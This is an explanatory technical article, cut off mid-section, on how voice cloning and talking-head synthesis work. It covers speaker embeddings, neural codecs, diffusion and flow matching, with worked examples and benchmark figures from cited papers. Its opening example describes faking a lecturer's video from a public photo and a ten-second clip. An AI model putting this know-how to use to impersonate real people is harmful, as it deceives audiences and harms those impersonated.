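# Voice cloning and talking-head synthesis: how they work, where they fall short, and what they do to trust in recordings

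## What the two technologies do and the methods they share

Voice cloning makes a computer speak any text in a particular person's voice. Talking-head synthesis animates a picture of a face so that the person appears to speak the words in a given audio track. Used separately, voice cloning can narrate an audiobook, and talking-head synthesis can match an actor's lips to the dialogue in a dubbed film. Together, they can produce a video of a person saying something they never said.

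*Voice Cloning* (Azzuni and El Saddik, 2025) defines voice cloning as replicating a specific person's voice with a text-to-speech system, which is software that reads written text aloud. Older systems needed extra training on each new speaker. Instant voice cloning, which research papers call zero-shot, needs only a short recording of the person and no retraining.

### From a script, a recording and a photograph to a video

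Software can make a video of a lecturer delivering a one-minute script that someone else wrote, using the photograph and ten-second welcome message on the lecturer's university page. It usually does this in four stages.

First, a network reduces the ten-second reference recording to numbers that describe how the lecturer sounds, regardless of the words spoken. A speech generator uses those numbers and the script to produce a minute of new speech. A motion generator then works out from this speech how the lips, jaw, eyes and head should move, producing 1,500 sets of positions for the minute at 25 frames a second. Finally, a renderer, the network that draws the frames, bends the photographed face to match each set of positions in turn.

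This input doesn't show the lecturer's habits of movement. A photograph captures one expression from one angle, so the motion generator bases the nods and blinks on what it learned from videos of other people. *Avatar V* (2026), which describes a video model from the company HeyGen, gives this as a reason to start instead from a reference video, which also captures the person's talking rhythm and habitual expressions.

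*Paper2Video* (Zhu, Lin and Shou, 2025) presents PaperTalker, a system that uses both technologies to turn a research paper into a conference talk. It writes slides and a script, then makes a presenter from the author's portrait and a short voice sample. F5-TTS, a voice-cloning model, generates the speech for each slide. Hallo2 then animates the head, or FantasyTalking animates the head and upper body. The whole process took 287 minutes on eight graphics processors, for talks that averaged just under four minutes. Generating the slides' clips in parallel cut this to 48 minutes. Without a presenter the process took 16 minutes, so the presenter accounted for nearly all of the computing. Ten human raters put the authors' real recordings first and PaperTalker's videos second.

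Generation has become much faster since, but commercial products still divide the work in the same way. *HeyGen Voice* (HeyGen Research, 2026) describes a model that takes a script, a recording of a person's voice and a picture of the scene, and produces speech that sounds as if the person had recorded it in that place. Generating the speech takes about a tenth of its playing time. A separate pipeline then renders the video.

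### How the models represent sound and faces

A digital recording is a waveform, a long list of numbers that each give the air pressure at one instant. At the 44.1 kHz rate that *HeyGen Voice* uses, ten seconds of speech take 441,000 numbers. A generator can produce the waveform directly, but this takes a lot of computation, and a single number carries almost no information about which word the speaker is saying.

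Most systems therefore work on a shorter representation called a mel spectrogram. Software cuts the waveform into short overlapping slices and measures the energy in each frequency band. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, which roughly matches human hearing. The result is a picture with time on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical axis. With a typical 80 bands and 90 slices a second, one second of speech becomes 7,200 numbers. The spectrogram leaves out how the individual sound waves line up in time, so another network, the vocoder, fills that in when it turns the spectrogram back into a waveform.

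A neural codec goes further and replaces sound with symbols. An encoder network compresses each short slice of sound. The codec then finds the nearest entries in a fixed list of codes and keeps only their numbers, which are called speech tokens. A decoder network turns the tokens back into sound. If a codec uses 75 slices a second and eight tokens per slice, each from a list of 1,024 codes, a second of speech takes 600 tokens, or 6,000 bits, compared with 384,000 bits for an ordinary 24 kHz waveform. Because the tokens come from a fixed list, a model can predict them one after another, as a language model predicts words. Tokens and mel spectrograms can also be combined, as in *HeyGen Voice*, where the codes come from an encoder that reads mel spectrograms.

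An embedding is a list of numbers that represents something, and similar things get similar lists. A speaker embedding represents a voice. Researchers compare two embeddings by their cosine, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Zhu and colleagues used this measure to compare ten-second segments of generated talks with the real authors' speech. PaperTalker scored 0.646, while Veo 3, a Google video generator that worked from a text prompt, scored 0.133. Even two genuine recordings of one person usually score below 1, so 0.646 does not mean that the copy is two-thirds correct.

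Talking-head systems also compress images of faces. A colour frame of 512 by 512 pixels holds 786,432 numbers, most of which describe skin, hair and background and barely change as the person talks. A latent space is a smaller set of numbers that one network learns to use in place of the full data, and that another network can turn back into a good likeness of the original. General-purpose latent spaces for images still mix a face's appearance with its motion. *Ditto* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a motion space, which holds only expression and head pose and describes each frame with 265 numbers.

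The generating network is very often a transformer. It takes a sequence, such as letters, speech tokens or video frames, and at each position computes a weight for every other position it may draw on. It mixes in information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and repeats this over many layers. The weights depend on the content, so distant parts of the sequence can affect each other. This matters for speech, where the end of a sentence can change the melody of its beginning, and for faces, where the lips close before the sound of a "b". *HeyGen Voice* uses a transformer to plan the speech, and Ditto uses one to generate the facial motion.

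### Diffusion

Many generators in both fields are diffusion models. These models learn to remove noise added to real examples, then make new data by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that this method could produce high-quality images, and later work on speech and faces follows it closely.

Training repeats one small exercise a great many times. The program takes a clean example x₀, which might be a mel spectrogram or a few seconds of facial motion. It picks a noise level t at random between 1 and 1,000, draws random noise ε, and mixes the two:

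xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ falls from almost 1 at the first level to almost 0 at the last. With the settings that Ho and colleagues chose, about 0.6 per cent of the original signal's strength is left at level 1,000. The network f receives the noisy mixture, the level t and a condition c, such as the sound track that the face should follow. It has to recover the clean example, and the loss, the quantity that training makes small, is the squared error averaged over all these random draws:

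L = average of ‖x₀ − f(xₜ, t, c)‖²

Li and colleagues train on this loss, with extra terms that keep the movement smooth. For example, suppose x₀ is a single number, 2, for how far the mouth is open, with aₜ = 0.64 and ε = −1. The mixture is 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1. If the network outputs 1.7, the loss is 0.3², or 0.09, and training adjusts the network slightly so that its next output in a similar case is closer to 2.

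Ho and colleagues trained their network to predict the noise instead of the clean signal. Given the noisy mixture, either one can be calculated from the other. *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) makes the same point by rewriting both the true and the predicted noise in terms of the clean signal. In the example, a predicted clean signal of 1.7 implies noise of −0.6, an error of 0.4. The choice of target changes how heavily each noise level counts in training, which can affect the results. Ho and colleagues got worse images in early experiments when they predicted the clean signal, but Ditto predicts clean motion and works well.

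To generate something new, the program starts at the highest noise level with only random numbers. The network predicts a clean signal from them. The program moves the numbers a short way towards that prediction, adds a little fresh noise, and runs the network again at the next level down. It repeats these steps until no noise is left.

Stopping after the first prediction would be much quicker, but the result would be poor. Under heavy noise, the same mixture could have come from many different clean signals, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average. For example, if the head could be turning left or right, the average is a head that does not turn. Taking small steps lets the process settle on one of the possibilities. The random start determines which one, so the same photograph and sound track can produce different head movements on two runs.

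Diffusion is slow because every step runs the whole network. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. Ditto uses 10, down from 50 in an earlier setting, with comparable quality. Many speech generators use flow matching, a related method that learns which direction to move noise to turn it into data.

### Guidance

A diffusion model may follow its condition only loosely, so a generated face may talk plausibly but slightly out of time with the words. An early remedy steered the model with a separate classifier, which had to learn to classify noisy data. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the need for this classifier. During training, they replaced the condition with a blank in a random share of the examples, so that a single network learned to predict both with and without the condition. Blanking the condition in 10 or 20 per cent of the examples worked better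 than blanking it in half.

At generation time the program runs the network twice at each step and exaggerates the difference between the two answers:

guided prediction = (1 + w) · f(xₜ, t, c) − w · f(xₜ, t, blank)

Suppose the network predicts a mouth opening of 0.6 with the sound track and 0.4 without it. The sound track accounts for the extra 0.2. With w = 0, the result is the ordinary prediction, 0.6. With w = 1, it is 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, and with w = 2, it is 1.0. At w = 5, it reaches 1.6, which may be wider than any real mouth opens. Ho and Salimans apply the formula to predicted noise, but applying it to predicted clean signals gives the same result because the two weights add up to 1.

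Papers use different scales for guidance, so a "guidance of 2" can mean two different settings. In *Generative Models* (2026), the weight λ equals 1 + w, so 0 means that the model ignores the condition and 1 means no extra guidance. *Pronunciation Editing for Finnish Speech using Phonetic Posteriorgrams* (2025) applies the first version to speech.

Guidance makes each output match what was requested more closely, but it reduces the variety among outputs. In Ho and Salimans' tests on small images, a slight amount (w = 0.1) made the generated collection more like real photographs, lowering the usual distance measure from 1.8 to 1.55. At w = 4 the distance rose to 26.2 because the pictures had become too much alike, although each clearly belonged to its class. A score for how clearly each image shows a recognisable object rose from 54 without guidance to 260 at w = 4. These results are for still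 images, so developers need to test voices and faces separately to find the best settings. In every application, guidance requires two runs of the network per step instead of one, unless the developers train a further model to imitate the guided result in a single run.

### A short history

In September 2016 the London company DeepMind published WaveNet, a network that generated speech one sample at a time, at 16,000 samples per second of audio. It sounded better than Google's best systems at the time, but it was too slow to use in products until a much faster version arrived a year later. In November 2016 Adobe demonstrated VoCo, an audio editor that could insert words a speaker had never said, using about 20 minutes of the person's recorded speech. Adobe never released it.

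By 2018 DeepMind researchers had reduced the recorded speech needed to clone a voice to a few minutes. That same year a Google team used networks built to verify who is speaking to represent new voices for one shared speech generator, and instant voice cloning developed from this method. Speech generators of that period, such as Google's Tacotron 2, turned text into a mel spectrogram, which a vocoder then converted into audio. Azzuni and El Saddik recount that Microsoft's VALL-E later predicted codec tokens instead of a spectrogram and could reproduce a speaker's emotion as well as their voice from a short clip.

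Early talking-head systems animated only the lips. Wav2Lip, from 2020, redraws the mouth in an existing picture or video to match a sound track and leaves the rest of the face unchanged. It is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network makes images while another learns to tell them from real ones. Li and colleagues credit the GAN systems with accurate lip movements and realistic texture, but not with lifelike expressions or head movement. Later systems used diffusion to animate the whole face. EMO, from 2024, generated entire frames from sound, so the head and brows moved with the speech. VASA-1 followed soon after and ran diffusion on a compact description of facial motion, which made it fast enough for live use.

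As of 2026, voice-cloning systems need only a few seconds of audio, rather than 20 minutes, and can read scripts in dozens of languages. A face that moves only at the mouth is a sign of an old or very cheap tool, though such tools remain in use. *A Lightweight Pipeline for Noisy Speech Voice Cloning and Accurate Lip* (2025), for example, pairs Wav2Lip with a voice-cloning model for computers with little processing power. Some current systems generate the voice and the picture together instead of in separate stages. *Narrating For You* (K, V and Das, 2026) does this for the voice and facial movement, using an image, a voice profile and a text, and large video generators such as Veo 3, OpenAI's Sora 2 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 do it for whole videos.

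## How a short recording becomes a description of a voice

Much of a voice's character comes from anatomy. The vocal folds vibrate on average about 120 times a second in men and 200 in women, according to *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers*, and listeners hear this rate as pitch. The throat and mouth above them act as a tube, about 18 cm long in men and 15 cm in women, which strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. These resonances, called formants, account for most of a voice's timbre, the quality that distinguishes two people speaking at the same pitch. In a plain tube closed at one end, the lowest resonance is about 490 Hz at 18 cm and 580 Hz at 15 cm.

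*Listeners form average-based representations of individual voice identities* made four distinct voices from each speaker's recordings by changing only pitch and timbre. The pitch shift was 3.78 semitones, which would raise a 120 Hz voice to about 149 Hz or lower it to about 96 Hz. Natural voices differ in more ways than this, and *Familiarity and Voice Representation* reports that no study had found a fixed set of acoustic measurements that reliably identifies a speaker. Accent helps identify a speaker, and so do habits of rhythm and melody, such as how fast a person talks, where they pause and which words they stress.

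A few seconds of speech reveal some of these traits much better than others. Pitch and timbre are present in nearly every vowel. An accent shows only in the sounds the speaker happens to use, and a ten-second message holds only about 25 words. Rhythm takes the longest to capture. In *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave one model between 30 seconds and 30 minutes of a person's speech. With longer recordings, up to about ten minutes, the generated speech generally matched the person's speaking rate, emphasis and intonation more closely, while the match in timbre hardly changed.

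Estimates of how much speech a system needs to capture timbre vary. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), speaker similarity dropped sharply with less than two seconds of speech and levelled off at four seconds. Listeners in *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026) rated the likeness at 3.87 out of 5 with a two-second reference and 4.03 with eight seconds, with overlapping margins of error. But in *RSE-TTS* (2026), similarity kept rising, from 0.378 at three seconds to 0.569 at 24, and *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) got its best Turkish clones from 20 to 30 seconds. These systems compress the recording in different ways, so the point where extra speech stops helping probably depends more on the system than on the voice.

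### Three ways to give a model the voice

Fine-tuning, also known as speaker adaptation, continues training an already trained speech generator on recordings and transcripts of one person's speech. In speaker encoding, a separate network, the speaker encoder, turns the recording into a summary of the voice called a speaker embedding in a single pass. The unchanged generator takes this embedding as an extra input alongside the text. Prompting gives the generator the recording itself instead of an embedding, as speech to continue.

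Arık, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu compared the first two methods in *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (2018). They trained a generator on 2,484 speakers, then used it to clone 108 others. Listeners rated how alike the clone and the real person sounded on a four-point scale. For comparison, two real recordings of the same person scored 3.91, and recordings of two different people scored 1.52.

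| Method | Time to clone a voice | Numbers stored per person | Similarity, 1 sample | Similarity, 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.5 to 5 minutes | about 25 million | 2.59 | 3.16 |
| Fine-tuning only the speaker embedding | about 8 hours | 128 | 2.66 | 2.95 |
| Speaker encoder | 1.5 to 3.5 seconds | 512 | 2.48 | 2.85 |

The methods performed similarly with one sample, but with ten, fine-tuning the whole model was clearly better because it could adjust 25 million numbers to suit the speaker. Adjusting so many numbers is a drawback when there is little speech to learn from. With one sample, the fully fine-tuned model sounded less natural than the encoder-based one (2.32 against 2.76 out of 5), and training had to stop early to keep the model from memorising the recordings. Fine-tuning only the embedding took hours because it needed far more training steps.

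The encoder's advantage was that it needed far less storage. At four bytes a number, the 25 million numbers in a fully fine-tuned model take up 100 MB, while the 512 in an embedding take up 2 KB. A service with a million customers would need 100 TB for the models or 2 GB for the embeddings. Real speech scored 4.66 for naturalness and no clone came near it, so the quality of these clones is long out of date, but the trade-off between likeness and convenience still shapes commercial products.

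Prompting came later, with Microsoft's VALL-E. The text input is the transcript of the reference recording followed by the new script. The program places the recording's speech tokens at the start of the output, as if the model had already generated them, and the model predicts the tokens that follow. The most likely continuation is the same person speaking in the same manner, so this method preserves fine detail that an embedding may lose.

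### How a speaker encoder learns

Many systems borrow their encoder from speaker verification, the task of checking whether a speaker is who they claim to be. Arık and colleagues trained a verification network to score their clones. It reduces recordings of a known speaker to one list of numbers and a test recording to another, then converts a similarity score for the two lists into a probability p that both come from the same person. Training minimises a loss, which is −ln p if the speakers are the same and −ln(1 − p) if they are different. With p = 0.8, the loss is 0.22 for the same speaker and 1.61 for different speakers. The recordings contain different words, so the network can't succeed by matching words, and training favours numbers that differ between people but stay steady from sentence to sentence.

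Speaker similarity is usually the cosine of two embeddings, a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose the lecturer's real voice has the embedding (2, 1, 2) and the clone has (1, 2, 2). The products add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 and each embedding has length 3, so the cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89. For a stranger's voice at (−2, 2, 1), the products with the lecturer's entries add up to −4 + 2 + 2 = 0, so the cosine is 0. Real embeddings have a few hundred entries, but the calculation is the same.

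An encoder trained to tell people apart keeps only what that task requires. Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) found in *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* that the embeddings widely used for speaker verification mainly capture timbre and pitch range and neglect rhythm. A generator that relies on such an embedding therefore gets little information about how the person paces a sentence. For the same reason, a high similarity score based on these embeddings doesn't show that the clone's pacing matches the person's.

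### Training the encoder together with the generator

The alternative is to train the encoder on the task it will be used for. When Arık and colleagues tried this in 2018, their encoder drifted towards an average voice, which kept the overall loss low but didn't sound like any particular speaker. So they trained the generator first, with one adjustable embedding per speaker, and then trained the encoder to predict those embeddings from recordings.

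*MiniMax-Speech* (2025), from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a system that successfully trains the encoder and generator together. The generator learns to predict the speech tokens of real recordings, and the corrections pass back through it into the encoder. So the encoder learns to keep whatever makes the person's speech easier to predict, which can include features that are useless for verifying a speaker's identity.

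Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confucius4-TTS*, use the same design and give the loss in full:

L = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, e, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The yᵢ are the speech tokens of the target recording, x is its text, and e is the speaker embedding, which comes from a different recording of the same person. The words in that other recording don't help predict the target, so training doesn't reward the encoder for including them in the embedding.

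This is also why the user doesn't have to supply a transcript of the reference. A model that continues a recording needs the transcript to work out where in its text input the recording ends and the new script begins. With an encoder, the reference enters as one list of numbers with no word order, and the text input holds only the new script. *MiniMax-Speech* uses "zero-shot" only for cloning from audio alone and calls cloning with a transcript "one-shot", though most papers use "zero-shot" for both.

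A transcript can still improve the likeness. Wang and colleagues' model can also continue the reference recording, which raised speaker similarity in all 11 languages tested. In nine of them it also raised the word error rate, the share of words (characters in Korean and Japanese) that a speech recogniser gets wrong. In English, similarity rose from 0.700 to 0.715 and the error rate from 1.49 to 1.68 per cent. Continuation worked much less well for Saygili and colleagues in Turkish, where the rate of skipped words was 21.9 per cent, against 1.7 per cent when the model received the reference audio separately. Their model takes the reference as a sequence without a transcript, a compromise that keeps more detail than a single embedding.

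### Cloning a voice into another language

Working without a transcript is most useful when the recording and the script are in different languages. Users may not be able to transcribe the recording accurately, and some dialects have no written form. Joining a transcript in one language to a script in another can also cause errors. With Japanese recordings and Chinese scripts, two transcript-based systems that Wang and colleagues tested, CosyVoice 2 and OmniVoice, got about half the characters wrong. Japanese uses many Chinese characters, so these models may have treated the script as Japanese. The problem is avoidable, since the newer CosyVoice 3 also uses the transcript and got about 7 per cent wrong.

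*X-Voice* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for a transcript of the prompt without adding a speaker encoder. The researchers first trained an ordinary prompted model on 420,000 hours of transcribed speech in 30 languages. They then used it to clone the voices in a set of high-quality real recordings, producing about 10,500 hours of new speech. In a second round of training, they used each synthetic clip as the prompt and the real recording as the target, and blanked out the prompt's transcript. The model learned to copy a voice from untranscribed audio while still imitating real speech. Because the transcript had also helped show how fast the person talks, they had to train another small network to estimate speaking rate from the sound.

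A cloned voice tends to keep its original accent when it speaks a new language. Xu and colleagues counter this by giving the model the target language twice, once with the text and once as a setting for the whole utterance. When an English speaker's voice read Chinese, the speech recogniser's error rate was 6.03 per cent without any language label, 6.05 with the label on the text alone, and 1.87 with both labels. Recogniser errors measure accent only indirectly, but a drop of that size is hard to explain unless the accent weakened.

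X-Voice's error rates across ten language pairs ranged from 2.15 per cent for a Korean voice reading English to 4.70 for an English voice reading Italian. Confucius4-TTS averaged 3.73 per cent over six pairs, ranging from 1.28 for a Korean voice reading Chinese to 6.16 for an English voice reading Chinese. These figures come from different tests. Wang and colleagues ran both systems on only one set, with seven source languages and Chinese scripts, where their error rates were almost equal at 2.96 and 3.03 per cent. Native or fluent listeners also compared Confucius4-TTS with five other systems, not including X-Voice, and ranked it first overall in three of four language pairs.

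A cloned voice can speak clearly without sounding much like the original speaker. In English-to-English tests, the transcript-free X-Voice had an error rate of only 2.29 per cent but a similarity score of 0.547, against 0.730 for real recordings. Listeners in several languages also found its voices slightly less like the originals without the transcript. Xu and colleagues attribute this to more standard pronunciation, which removes part of what makes an accented speaker recognisable.

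Academic speech is harder to clone than these benchmarks suggest. In *One Voice, Many Tongues*, Abebe and Moslem (2026) cloned the voices of English-speaking conference presenters to read scientific text in Arabic, French and Chinese. The lowest word error rate among the models they compared was 5.0 per cent in French and 20.9 per cent in Arabic. No model was best on every measure. In French, Qwen3-TTS made the fewest errors but had a similarity of 0.533, while OmniVoice reached 0.753 with an error rate of 7.9 per cent.

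### Instant and professional cloning

Companies offer both options in the 2018 trade-off: instant cloning, which is ready within seconds, and "professional" cloning, which fine-tunes a model, or a small part of one, on a longer recording, typically about half an hour. *MiniMax-Speech* describes a professional version that adjusts only the speaker embedding, so the company can keep one generator for all customers. Saygili and colleagues instead train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the unchanged model. Training takes about two minutes and raises speaker similarity well above that of instant cloning. One base model can work with many adapters, which removes most of the storage problem.

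Longer recordings may improve delivery most. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-TTS for each of 37 speakers, using an average of 1.7 hours of speech per person, and compared these copies with instant clones made from ten seconds. Listeners rated how closely the rhythm and intonation matched the real person reading the same sentence. Fine-tuning raised the rating from 2.94 to 3.47 out of 5 in Chinese, and from 3.13 to 3.27 in English. The usual similarity score rose by only 0.01 in each language, as expected if rhythm has little effect on it. Errors rose from 0.73 to 1.78 per cent of characters in Chinese and from 1.32 to 1.93 per cent of words in English.

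Fine-tuning may not be necessary for this. Chen and colleagues also built a model that compresses a ten-minute recording into 32 lists of numbers and needs no training on the speaker. It scored 3.53 in both languages and made fewer errors than the fine-tuned copies. Only three people rated each clip, so its narrow lead in Chinese is weak evidence that it is better, but it performed about as well as models trained on the speaker.

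### What comes in with the voice

A reference recording also captures hiss, echo and the speaker's mood. Prompted models copy these readily, because a recording made in an echoing hall would naturally continue in the same hall. Using an encoder doesn't fully prevent this copying. Confucius4-TTS uses an embedding to plan the speech, but the stage that produces the sound also receives the reference's mel spectrogram, which includes the background. Some evaluations even count the copying as success. Xu and colleagues told listeners to consider "background consistency" when rating how similar two voices were.

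Cleaning the recording first can help, but it can also remove part of the voice. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer*, noise removal helped with amateur recordings but slightly reduced similarity to the original voice with clean studio ones. For video, the echo should also suit the room on screen, which cleaning alone can't achieve.

Emotion is harder to remove because it changes the pitch, pace and loudness that also help identify the speaker. It carries over from the reference in *MiniMax-Speech* too, despite the encoder. Wang and colleagues note that a model can vary its delivery more when it works from the embedding alone than when it continues the reference. If the lecturer recorded the ten-second welcome message in a cheerful tone, a model that continues it may read a lecture on famine in the same tone.

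## How new speech is generated in the copied voice

A generator turns the script into sound, using a speaker embedding or a reference recording to copy the voice. Some generators produce speech tokens one after another, as a chatbot produces words. Others use flow matching to turn noise into a whole spectrogram. Many systems combine the two, using tokens to set the words and their timing, and flow matching to add the detail that makes the voice sound like a particular person.

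### Predicting speech tokens

*Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced VALL-E, the Microsoft model that first treated voice cloning as language modelling. VALL-E works on tokens from EnCodec, a neural codec that cuts each second of speech into 75 slices and describes each slice with eight tokens.

The first of the eight tokens contributes the most, and each later token corrects the error that remains. Suppose one number in a slice is 7.3, and the first list of codes contains 0, 5 and 10. The codec picks 5, which leaves an error of 2.3. The second list contains −2, 0 and 2, so the codec adds 2, which leaves an error of 0.3 for the third list. Real codes stand for whole lists of numbers, but the procedure is the same.

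VALL-E uses one network for the first token of every slice. It reads the text and the tokens of the reference recording, then predicts the new tokens c₁, c₂ and so on in order:

p(c₁ … c_T | text, reference) = p(c₁ | text, reference) × p(c₂ | text, reference, c₁) × … × p(c_T | text, reference, c₁ … c_T₋₁)

At each step the network gives a probability to each of the 1,024 codes, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. The network has to work in order because it also determines how long the sentence lasts, which depends on how fast the person talks. Once it finishes, the number of slices is fixed, so a second network can fill in the other seven tokens for all the slices at once. This second network runs only seven times, however long the sentence is.

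Because the system generates speech by random sampling, the same script can sound different each time. When Wang, Chen and colleagues generated "I must do something about it" twice, only one version stressed "must".

VALL-E was trained on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 people, while earlier systems used at most a few hundred hours. The recordings had no transcripts, so the researchers generated transcripts with a speech recogniser, which left some errors. Given three seconds of speech from speakers who were not in its training data, VALL-E had a word error rate of 5.9 per cent and a speaker similarity of 0.580. The best earlier system they tested, YourTTS, scored 7.7 per cent and 0.337, and real recordings scored 2.2 per cent and 0.754. Listeners rated VALL-E's likeness to the speaker at 4.38 out of 5, close to the 4.5 for real speech.

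### Why the number of tokens governs speed

A language model runs once for every token it generates, and each run has to wait for the one before. If VALL-E generated all its tokens this way, a second of speech, with 75 slices of 8 tokens each, would take 600 runs. With a codec that uses 25 slices a second and one token per slice, it would take 25. If each run takes 10 milliseconds, 600 runs take 6 seconds and 25 runs take 0.25 seconds, giving real-time factors of 6 and 0.25.

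Long sequences also make each run slower, because a transformer compares every new token with all the earlier ones. Ten seconds of speech requires about 18 million comparisons at 600 tokens a second and about 31,000 at 25 tokens a second.

The Index Speech Team (2026) reports in *IndexTTS 2.5 Technical Report* that lowering its codec's rate from 50 to 25 tokens a second cut the language model's real-time factor from 0.232 to 0.119 on the same hardware.

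However, one token per slice carries little information. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. One version uses 25 tokens a second, each chosen from 32,768 codes. That comes to 375 bits a second, compared with 6,000 for VALL-E's codec, so another network has to supply the missing detail.

Another solution is to keep several tokens per slice but use the large network only for the first. *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model with four billion parameters that generates the first token of each slice and a four-layer network that generates the other nine. The codec divides audio with 44,100 samples a second into slices of 2,048 samples, which gives about 21.5 slices, or 215 tokens, a second. A second version of Qwen3-TTS works similarly, with 12.5 slices a second and 16 tokens per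 slice.

| Design | Slices a second | Tokens per slice | Tokens a second | Runs of the large networks for ten seconds of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of VALL-E's tokens in one sequence | 75 | 8 | 600 | 6,000 |
| VALL-E as built | 75 | 8 | 600 | 757 |
| Qwen3-TTS, one token per slice | 25 | 1 | 25 | 250 |
| Fish Audio S2 | 21.5 | 10 | 215 | 215 |
| Qwen3-TTS, 16 tokens per slice | 12.5 | 16 | 200 | 125 |

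Speed depends on the smaller networks as well as on how many times the large network runs. When Hu and colleagues served one user at a time, the larger Qwen3-TTS model had a real-time factor of 0.253 with one token per slice and 0.313 with 16. With six users at once, the factors were 0.725 and 0.463, making the 16-token version faster. The single-token version uses flow matching to make its spectrograms, and that stage slowed sharply under load.

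These newer codecs also change what the first token encodes. In VALL-E, it carries much of the voice. When Wang, Chen and colleagues withheld the reference recording from the first network, speaker similarity fell from 0.585 to 0.236, while the word error rate stayed at 5.9 per cent. In Fish Audio S2 and the 16-token Qwen3-TTS, the first token is instead trained to match the internal activity of a network that has learned the structure of speech. The large model then works with something closer to text, which suits a language model, and the later tokens add the sound.

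The tokens still depend on each other. In *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis* (2026), researchers replaced Fish Audio S2's first tokens with those from another recording and kept the rest. The word error rate rose from 13.0 to 22.8 per cent, probably because the later tokens were correcting errors left by the original first tokens.

### Skipped and repeated words

A model that predicts tokens has no built-in marker for the word it has reached. At each step it infers its position from the attention weights, which link the speech so far to the text. Repeated words make this difficult. In "a very, very small effect", the positions after each "very" look almost the same, so the model may skip one "very" or add a third. The mistake then becomes part of the input for the next step, so the model may not recover.

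Wang, Chen and colleagues reported that some words in VALL-E's speech were missing, duplicated or unclear. They attributed these errors to the model's attention mechanism, which could move through the text out of order. They also found that searching for the most probable sequence could make the model loop endlessly, which is one reason VALL-E draws its tokens at random.

A later version, *VALL-E R* (2024), addresses the problem with monotonic alignment, which lets the position in the text move only forwards. *VALL-E 2* (2024) instead stabilises the choice of tokens by taking account of recent repetition. It was the first model of this kind to match human recordings on two standard test sets, and its word error rate on audiobook sentences was 2.44 per cent.

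Awkward sentences still cause more errors. Fish Audio S2 gets 0.54 per cent of characters wrong on ordinary Chinese test sentences, but 5.99 per cent on a set full of repeated words and tongue-twisters. Its predecessor got 17 per cent wrong on that set.

### Flow matching as filling a gap

Flow matching can generate speech without choosing tokens. *F5-TTS* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used open model trained on about 95,000 hours of English and Chinese speech. The model has 336 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as Fish Audio S2's language model.

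The model is trained to fill gaps in recordings. The training program hides between 70 and 100 per cent of a recording's mel spectrogram, and the model reconstructs the hidden part from the visible part and the full transcript. To clone a voice, the model does the same task with the reference recording as the visible part and the new speech as the gap. Its text input is the reference recording's transcript followed by the script for the new speech.

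The program has to set the length of the gap before it starts. F5-TTS assumes that the person will get through the new text at the same number of characters a second as in the reference:

new duration = reference duration × (characters in the script ÷ characters in the transcript)

If the lecturer's ten-second welcome message has 150 characters, a 90-character sentence gets six seconds. This preserves the overall pace, but it can give too little time to text that has few characters and many syllables. For example, "1,738" has five characters but takes ten or eleven syllables to read out in full, so software needs to spell out such numbers first.

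The two parts together last 16 seconds, which is 1,500 spectrogram frames at F5-TTS's rate. The text has 240 characters, so the program adds 1,260 filler symbols to make the lengths equal. The model gets no labels showing which frames belong to which letter, so it has to learn this from examples.

F5-TTS builds on E2 TTS, an earlier Microsoft model that joined the padded text directly to the spectrogram. When Chen, Niu and colleagues trained a small copy of E2 TTS on Chinese, 7 per cent of the test sentences came out mostly wrong throughout training. F5-TTS first passes the text through a few separate layers, which combine information about each letter with information about its neighbours, and then joins the result to the spectrogram. In small models trained on the same data, this design had an error rate of 4.17 per cent, against 9.63 per cent for E2 TTS.

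Setting the length in advance also changes the kind of mistake a model makes. It can still skip a word, but it can't repeat one indefinitely. On 100 deliberately difficult sentences, F5-TTS left out 2.40 per cent of words but added only 0.18 per cent. CosyVoice, a token-based system, left out 2.74 per cent and added 1.93 per cent, although its test used different reference recordings.

### From noise to speech in a straight line

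During training, the program draws random noise ε with the same shape as the clean spectrogram x, and mixes the two:

xₜ = (1 − t) · ε + t · x

Here t runs from 0, which is pure noise, to 1, which is clean speech. That is the opposite direction from the noise levels in diffusion. As t increases, each value moves in a straight line from noise to speech at a constant velocity of x − ε. The network v receives the mixture, the time t and the condition c, which consists of the text and the visible speech. It has to predict the velocity, and the loss is the average squared error over the hidden frames:

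L = average of ‖v(xₜ, t, c) − (x − ε)‖²

Suppose one spectrogram value is 2 in the real recording and the noise in its place is −1. The true velocity is 2 − (−1) = 3. Halfway along, at t = 0.5, the mixture is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. If the network predicts a velocity of 2.6, the loss for this value is 0.4², or 0.16.

When the program generates new speech, it has only the noise. It asks the network for a velocity, moves every value a short way in that direction, and repeats:

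new value = old value + step size × predicted velocity

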